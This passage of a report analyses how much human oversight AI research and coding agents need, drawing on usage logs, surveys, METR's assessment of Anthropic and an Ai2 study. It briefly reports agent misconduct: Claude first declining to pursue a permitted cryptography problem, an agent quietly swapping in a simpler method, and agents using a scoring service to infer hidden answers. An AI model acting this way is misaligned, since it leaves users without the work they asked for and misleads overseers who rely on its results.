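Anthropic's work on cryptography needed less technical guidance. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages designed to be secure against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. One researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

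The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK. According to Anthropic, human input was limited to project management questions, such as how to track ideas and which software to use for checks. The agents supplied the technical ideas and corrected each other. One dismissed the crucial idea too early, but another found a way to make it work.

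For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, though much weaker than their designers had believed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also attributes the discovery partly to AI. The article is useful support because the university's researchers helped design HAWK and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the attack.

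The human contribution is even clearer in Anthropic's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its scaffold to look for new ideas. The researcher next suggested a harder version of the problem and sent three further substantive messages over the next three days, telling Claude to aim for a publishable result, keep the same target and ignore easy findings.

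None of the five messages contained any cryptography. They supplied ambition and persistence, which the agents in the shadow evaluations had also lacked. But this still took a form of research judgment, because somebody had to believe that a better attack might exist and refuse to accept an easier problem.

Claude developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the method and preparing the paper. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. The AES attack would require encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it, and people had to check the argument instead. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, describes the two results as very different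 in quality. Readers could not have judged that difference from the low number of prompts or from a successful test.

### What a proof checker replaces

When a result is a mathematical theorem, a proof checker such as Lean can do much of the checking that people would otherwise do by hand. The model or a person first writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then verifies that every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved results.

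Two OpenAI releases show why this matters. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) covers ten proof attempts from February. The company initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after outside experts examined it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten further results, on problems that had been open for at least a decade according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). This time the model also formalised each argument in Lean, so readers no longer had to rely on anyone's impression that it looked right.

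Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant. A definition may be slightly wrong, or an assumption may be so strong that nothing satisfies it, in which case the theorem is true but useless. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so even a familiar formula may not mean what a reader expects. The reader should also confirm that the proof does not rely on an extra, unproved assumption. This review usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and the formal language.

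The checker also does not compare the formal theorem with the written paper. In OpenAI's August release, people prepared the manuscripts with the model before it formalised the arguments. An introduction could therefore exaggerate a result even if the formal proof is correct.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it first, so credit is a separate question. Abdelmoneum and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an OpenAI researcher who announced that GPT-5 had solved an open problem, when someone had already solved it. A literature search might catch such a case, but credit is often harder to divide. The attack on HAWK, for example, depended both on earlier researchers, who had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, and on Mythos Preview, which found the symmetry.

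People may also not understand why a result is true, even when its proof is valid. This hardly matters to an engineer who only needs to know that a program meets its specification, but it matters more to researchers who want to extend an idea or judge whether a weakness in one encryption method threatens another. Anthropic expects people to become a bottleneck in assessing whether AI results are valid, new and useful. Proof checkers can help people assess validity, but they may make it harder to keep up with judging what is new and useful, because they let models produce many more correct theorems than anyone has time to read.

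### Missing failures and incomplete records

Successful projects are more likely to become case reports than failed ones. Sumner began the Bun rewrite as a week-long test and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, there might have been no detailed account of it. Anthropic mentions several weaker attacks on other methods but does not say how many attempts produced nothing. OpenAI's February release is more informative because it includes all ten proof attempts, at least five of which the company thought were probably correct. Min and colleagues also include their weaker campaigns, the worst of which scored 20.4%.

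The companies have a commercial interest in making their models look independent, and in most cases the people who intervened also decided what to record. These people may leave out small corrections without meaning to, or call something maintenance that others would call guidance. An appendix to OpenAI's February proofs gives examples intended to simulate the staff's manual exchanges with the models. Such examples can show the style of the help, but outsiders cannot count the interventions from them. A complete log of messages, with the time people spent reading and checking, would be better evidence than a list written from memory.

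## Usage records from coding and research agents at work

Companies that sell coding agents keep such logs for far more sessions than any research team could watch. The most detailed analysis of how people supervise these agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and from the public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but in the API data it can analyse only separate tool calls, such as a command to edit a file or send a message, because it can't reliably link them into sessions.

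To protect customers' privacy, Claude reads their sessions instead of Anthropic's staff and classifies, for example, how complex a task was and why the work stopped. The staff see grouped results and check the classifications against internal data where they can. The software directly records some figures, such as how long Claude worked before stopping, so these don't depend on Claude's judgment.

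Most work in Claude Code is ordinary software engineering, which people can test and review more easily than research. The usage records are therefore better evidence about the coding in a research project than about choosing questions or interpreting results.

### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic measures autonomy by how long turns last. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed during the study, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

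The line rose smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that regular users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. Even if the model stayed the same, someone who has watched an agent succeed for several weeks may leave it alone for longer. Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

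The smooth line suggests that capability isn't the only cause, but it isn't conclusive. It shows a seven-day average, and users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would spread the effect of a release over time. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which is stronger evidence because the models had presumably not become worse. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people had also gone back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

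Longer turns are also an unreliable sign that an agent needs less help. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and subagents can shorten a turn by working in parallel. If users kept giving Claude the same tasks, its turns might become shorter even as it needed less human help.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

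Experienced users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more often, because interruption replaces approval as their way to catch mistakes. Suppose Claude is about to run a test on the wrong dataset. A new user who reviews every action before it runs can refuse this one, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval has to notice the test and stop it. This user has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and interruptions may rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

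Counting interruptions per turn could also exaggerate the increase, because the rate per turn can rise while the rate per hour falls. Suppose new users' turns average one minute and experienced users' turns average three (both figures are invented). A new user who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts once every 20 minutes of agent work, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every 33 minutes.

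Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible for the people who interrupt, but they may not be the ones who approve everything automatically, since the interruption and automatic approval rates are separate averages. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading repeated requests, could also lead people to turn on automatic approval. The interruption rate also can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users don't interrupt.

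The comparison is also between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The API data show a similar pattern. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that the more steps a task has, the harder it is to approve each one.

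### When the agent stops itself

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of the user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
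|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
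| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for access and approval make up 23% of Claude's stops, and they depend more on the agent's permissions than on its abilities. A more capable model might not need to ask which approach is better, but it would still need a password to log in to a protected system. Some interruptions also have little to do with the agent's abilities, such as when a user changes the requirements halfway through a task.

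A supervisor can watch an agent much less if it asks questions, but Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes, also affect how many questions it asks. More importantly, an agent can only ask about a problem it has noticed. In the shadow evaluations described earlier, for example, the agents committed to weak papers without recognising that they needed a different approach.

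### Who makes the decisions

Counting how often work stops for human input gives equal weight to supplying a password and setting a new research plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines who made each decision. A model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

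Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. A typical prompt from a novice in the task led to about five actions and one from an expert led to 12, a difference of 140%. Most of that difference seems to come from factors other than expertise, such as the kind of work. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found 9% more actions per prompt for each step on its five-point expertise scale, which compounds to 41% over the four steps from novice to expert.

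Experts also succeeded more often. What Anthropic calls verified success requires a clear sign that the work succeeded, such as a passing test. After similar adjustments, novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people of intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

A project with few prompts may therefore still depend heavily on the person who wrote them. This evidence is somewhat circular, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. The wide gap between novices and everyone else is still consistent with the Bun rewrite, where the engineer wrote little code but had to recognise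 a bad workaround.

### Success without corrections

The February study also reported that Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per internal Claude session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The share of sessions that fell short of this standard therefore dropped from about 74% to 24%. If the measure is accurate, staff now need to intervene in a much smaller share of these sessions.

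"Open-ended" has a narrower meaning here than in the expert-judged research. Anthropic uses it for problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In its example, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and within about two hours Claude had traced the crashes to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but it could test a fix by checking whether the crashes stopped. Questions such as whether a paper's main claim is interesting have no such test.

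A Claude model also judged which sessions had succeeded. It may be lenient towards work by Claude models, and engineers may find some mistakes only after a session has ended. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In the June study of Claude Code users, people in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, but at least partial success in 89%. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 76%, which covers Anthropic's staff and uses another definition.

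OpenAI's internal figures are lower but have also risen quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention changed as follows between March and October 2026:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

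In an earlier analysis, from September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks in the longer band during the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes human help would therefore greatly overstate what the agents could do alone. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome its AI classifier labeled uncertain, and these may include much of the work that is hardest to check.

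The increase within each company is more informative than the difference between them, because OpenAI groups tasks by length, Anthropic groups them by how open-ended they are, and each company uses its own classifier. A short task can be very open-ended, and an eight-hour one may consist of routine steps, so these numbers don't show that Anthropic's agents need half as much help as OpenAI's.

### Choosing the next step

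A session can succeed because the researcher steered it well, so Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better direction than the researcher. The team used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, the team found a moment when the researcher sent the work off course before it recovered.

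Several Claude models then saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments. In April 2026, it preferred Claude Mythos Preview's choice in 64%.

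Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. To check whether the judge simply favoured AI suggestions, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in these cases, which suggests that it wasn't simply favouring AI.

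The two results make it possible to estimate how a model would do across a normal mix of decisions. Let q be the share of decisions that resemble the detours, and assume the rest resemble the strong choices. The share of decisions on which the model does better is then

W = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

| Share of decisions that are detours (q) | Share on which the model does better (W) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
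| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

The 64% figure doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The model would win more often than the researcher only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for experienced staff. If a quarter were detours, someone who always followed the model would make a better choice than the researcher in 31 decisions out of 100 and an equal or worse choice in the other 69.

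This calculation is rough. It uses 20% as Mythos Preview's score, although Anthropic gives that number for its models in general, and it leaves out decisions that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. It also counts every decision equally, although avoiding one week-long detour could outweigh several slightly worse choices elsewhere.

The judge knows how the session ended, and this hindsight affects both sets of moments. A sensible experiment that happened to fail may look like a detour, which makes it easier for the model to win, while a lucky guess may look like a strong choice, which makes it harder. As measures of the model's judgment, 64% may therefore be too high and 20% too low.

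Both models faced the same 129 moments, so the way those moments were selected doesn't explain the improvement from one model to the next. Chance could explain some of it, because with a sample this size each percentage has a margin of error of 8 to 9 points. Opus 4.5's 51% is therefore statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The increase is still evidence that models are getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes. To show that models could take over directing a project, Anthropic would also need a rising score on the decisions that researchers already make well.

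A model with these scores is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. The researcher still has to recognise when the model's advice is better than their own judgment, and the test didn't measure whether researchers can do that.

### How scientists follow up

Outside the AI companies, the best comparable record comes from academic scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to its models. On average, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

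Some follow-ups ask for an explanation of a correct answer, so a follow-up rate of one third doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. When a scientist doesn't follow up, the answer may have been good, or the scientist may have corrected it by hand, checked it against a paper or given up. Scientists may follow up more on expert work because the AI makes more mistakes there, or because they care more about getting the details right.

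Many of these requests also involved much less autonomy than a research agent has. The messages came from ordinary chats and a work mode as well as from Codex. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and asking for a clearer summary is quite different from stopping an experiment.

智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, breaks down the messages about research ideas. Scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had in about 36% of them, brought a specific question for it to work on in another 35%, and asked it to propose research questions in about 23%. Scientists therefore provided the starting point about 70% of the time, though a conversation can change an idea considerably after that.

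OpenAI classified the messages automatically and did not read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but ruled out a human check of the categories (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). The participants had also signed up for an AI programme, so they may be more willing than their colleagues to rely on AI's answers. Even so, about 45% of the 251 scientists who answered OpenAI's questions said the time they spent checking or correcting output limited its value. In *AI in Science*, Google's researchers similarly report substantial demand for ways to verify output, along with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026).

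### Tasks that change as users grow bolder

All of these records come from companies that sell the agents. The Next Web notes that no independent party has verified any of OpenAI's figures on Codex use. The companies decide which numbers to publish, and outsiders can't reclassify the sessions to see whether the results hold. The figures may still be accurate, and both companies include unflattering ones, such as the 20% in the next-step test. But anyone who accepts a surprising trend is largely trusting the company's own classifier.

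People also change what they ask for, a problem that even perfect classification wouldn't solve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reports that among the academic researchers in its programme, the heaviest users asked for work of four hours or more in nearly 7% of requests, compared with 3.5% for others in their field. In the June study of Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%.

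Harder tasks can hide progress. Suppose people have to step in on 10% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. If a fifth of the tasks are long, they step in on 20% of tasks overall:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

A better model cuts the two rates to 5% and 40%, and its users respond by making three fifths of their tasks long:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

The model needs less help with both kinds of task, yet people step in more often. The 26% is still the relevant number for judging how much supervision a laboratory needs, because it reflects the work the laboratory actually gives the model, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model has improved.

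An agent's success rate can also rise while the agent stays the same, because users learn which jobs it does well and may stop giving it the others. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, and that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, because the mix of work within a group can still change. The success rates given earlier were 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for inference coding. If checks rose from 40% to 60% of a group containing only these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would go from 47% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

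Human attention to agents changes along with the tasks. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if its staff had done nothing but watch agents, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. Any fall in interventions may therefore be partly due to people having less time to notice problems.

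## Surveys, interviews and an outside assessment of a laboratory

Usage logs record when people step in, but not what they would have achieved without an agent, so AI companies also survey their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model.

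This is an estimate of how much researchers gain from AI, not how much the AI needs them. But if output quadruples and quality stays the same, each result takes a quarter as much human time. The poll doesn't show whether people spend that time choosing problems, checking results or restarting agents that have stopped.

Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. Self-reported gains have risen quickly. Anthropic reported a median of two for Claude Opus 4.5, according to a thread quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. But fewer than 20 people took part in that survey, so comparing the two medians is a poor way to measure the difference between the models.

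### A survey on replacing junior researchers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a smaller survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The model had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven chose the lowest option, a chance of less than 50%. After contacting the other five to clarify what they meant, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

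The most serious objection in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, is that the survey's lowest answer option covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

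Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have nudged them towards lower estimates. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Anthropic began the survey by explaining that it would use the results to rule a risk level in or out, and in the main table it asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

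Even a well-designed survey on this question could miss an important change. METR points out that AI might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the overall direction. Progress could then become much faster even though no model had replaced a researcher. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based this mainly on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science.

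### Feeling faster and being faster

METR's doubts about surveys come partly from a trial it ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

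The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved greatly since then, but the developers' misjudgment of it is more relevant to current surveys. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, and the developers thought they took about 0.79 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the real gain would be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the bias is the same for other people, newer models and a question about output.

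The wording of a question can also change the answer considerably. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that AI encourages people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project.

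Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway. The poll was still about output, which isn't the same as value. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people using the tools.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the survey isn't representative.

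### Why METR changed its trial

It has become difficult to run a new trial of how much faster current agents make people. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. In February 2026, METR announced that the data were unreliable and that it would redesign the study.

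The main problem was that more developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long each task took.

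Held-back tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose that they make up a third of a developer's normal working time and that AI would cut the time they take by 70%, compared with 10% for the tasks the developer submits. The real saving is

⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 70% = 30%

but the trial would find only 10%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

The refusals are stronger evidence of how attached developers have become to agents than of how much time agents save, because developers in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

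METR's plans include shorter, more intensive experiments and trials in which everyone does the same task. Its November pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 had a fixed task and let everyone use AI. This design avoids the refusals and the selection of tasks, but it only compares the two models with each other, so it can't show how much either adds to a person working without AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

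METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured whether the company's models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

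METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
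| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times | Not given |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

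METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. But Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for.

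A twofold acceleration is compatible with researchers who produce four times as much, because some parts of the work may not have become faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up S when a share f of the work becomes s times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If s is 4 and f is two thirds, S is 2. The remaining third might be spent waiting for training runs or for somebody to review code. But benchmark progress is not the same as research output, and the two figures could also differ because the researchers overestimated their gains.

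### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR describe in general terms what was missing, which included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

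Readers can judge the argument from the benchmark index themselves, but they have to trust METR for the rest. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

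Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. METR saw much more in the November assessment but could publish a smaller share of it.

The assessment also showed that the wording of a company's own report can matter. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor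 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The public version gave readers little reason to suspect this.

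### The work people still do

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic's progress doubled while people were still essential. METR had warned about a similar situation in May, when it objected to treating full replacement as the test.

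Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people chose the problems, decided which results to trust and recognised when an approach was a dead end. Code review had become a bottleneck, and Anthropic added an automated Claude reviewer. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful to human reviewers but leaves most of those bugs undetected.

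Human attention has become scarce in other ways. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the waiting agents may only need a password, so the delays don't prove that agents need expert guidance.

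METR's figure of two can't settle this either. People might be giving each project as much guidance as before while agents finish their part sooner, or they might be giving much less. Counting interventions or human hours per project would help distinguish the two cases, but METR's estimate measures neither.

The assessment is even less informative about open-ended research, because its benchmarks use tasks with clear answers. METR considers the link between benchmark scores and broader real-world capability uncertain. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments competently but wrote papers that experts rejected. A model could get better at running experiments, and score higher on the benchmarks, without getting better at deciding which paper to write.

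### What scientists want to check

Most scientists don't work at an AI company and can't rely on its internal tools and tests. Ai2, an institute that develops open AI models and scientific software, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). The study was exploratory and did not test any particular agent, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). The study helps show what scientists worry about, but not how many share a worry.

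Many participants wanted to hand over time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. But they also wanted to check more than the final answer, including which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. Ai2 grouped their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

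Coding and data processing are among the tasks agents do best, so the scientists mostly want to delegate work that agents can do. They also have good reason to want to inspect the method. One agent described earlier replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one when training ran slowly, and the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment used the scoring service to work out hidden answers. A scientist who looked only at the final numbers could have missed either problem. Agents can keep detailed logs, but someone still has to read them or trust a program to do it.

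Ai2 proposes tests for some of these concerns. One would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another whether a coding agent opens files without permission. Ai2 still has to develop and try out the tests with scientists. They would measure how an agent behaves while it works, which most of the scores in earlier sections leave out, since an agent can read confidential data while completing a task perfectly.

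The participants disagreed about which parts of research people should keep for themselves. One biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, whereas Liao and colleagues found that scientists in OpenAI's programme often ask AI to propose what to investigate when they are exploring a new direction. Expert judges have found agents much weaker at choosing questions than at running experiments, which gives the biologist some support, but only until models improve at this.

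Other reasons for oversight would remain even as models improved. Participants wanted a person to be responsible for the results, however good the agent was. Some also worried about losing the ability to do the work themselves. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Automating a familiar procedure may just save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee who has never done it by hand may find it harder to notice when an agent does it wrong.

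## Arguments and forecasts about how the need for people will change

Forecasts of how much supervision research agents will need mostly extend the trends described so far. Two short calculations, one about the mistakes agents make and one about the time people take, show why extending those trends is harder than it looks.

### Fewer mistakes and longer projects

Suppose that every mistake an agent makes needs one correction from a person. The number of interventions in a project is then roughly

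I = n × q

where n is the number of steps and q is the share of steps that go wrong. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and gets 1% of them wrong needs about ten interventions. A newer model that gets only 0.1% wrong needs one. But if people respond by giving the newer model a project of 10,000 steps, it needs ten again. Interventions per project fall only if reliability improves faster than projects grow.

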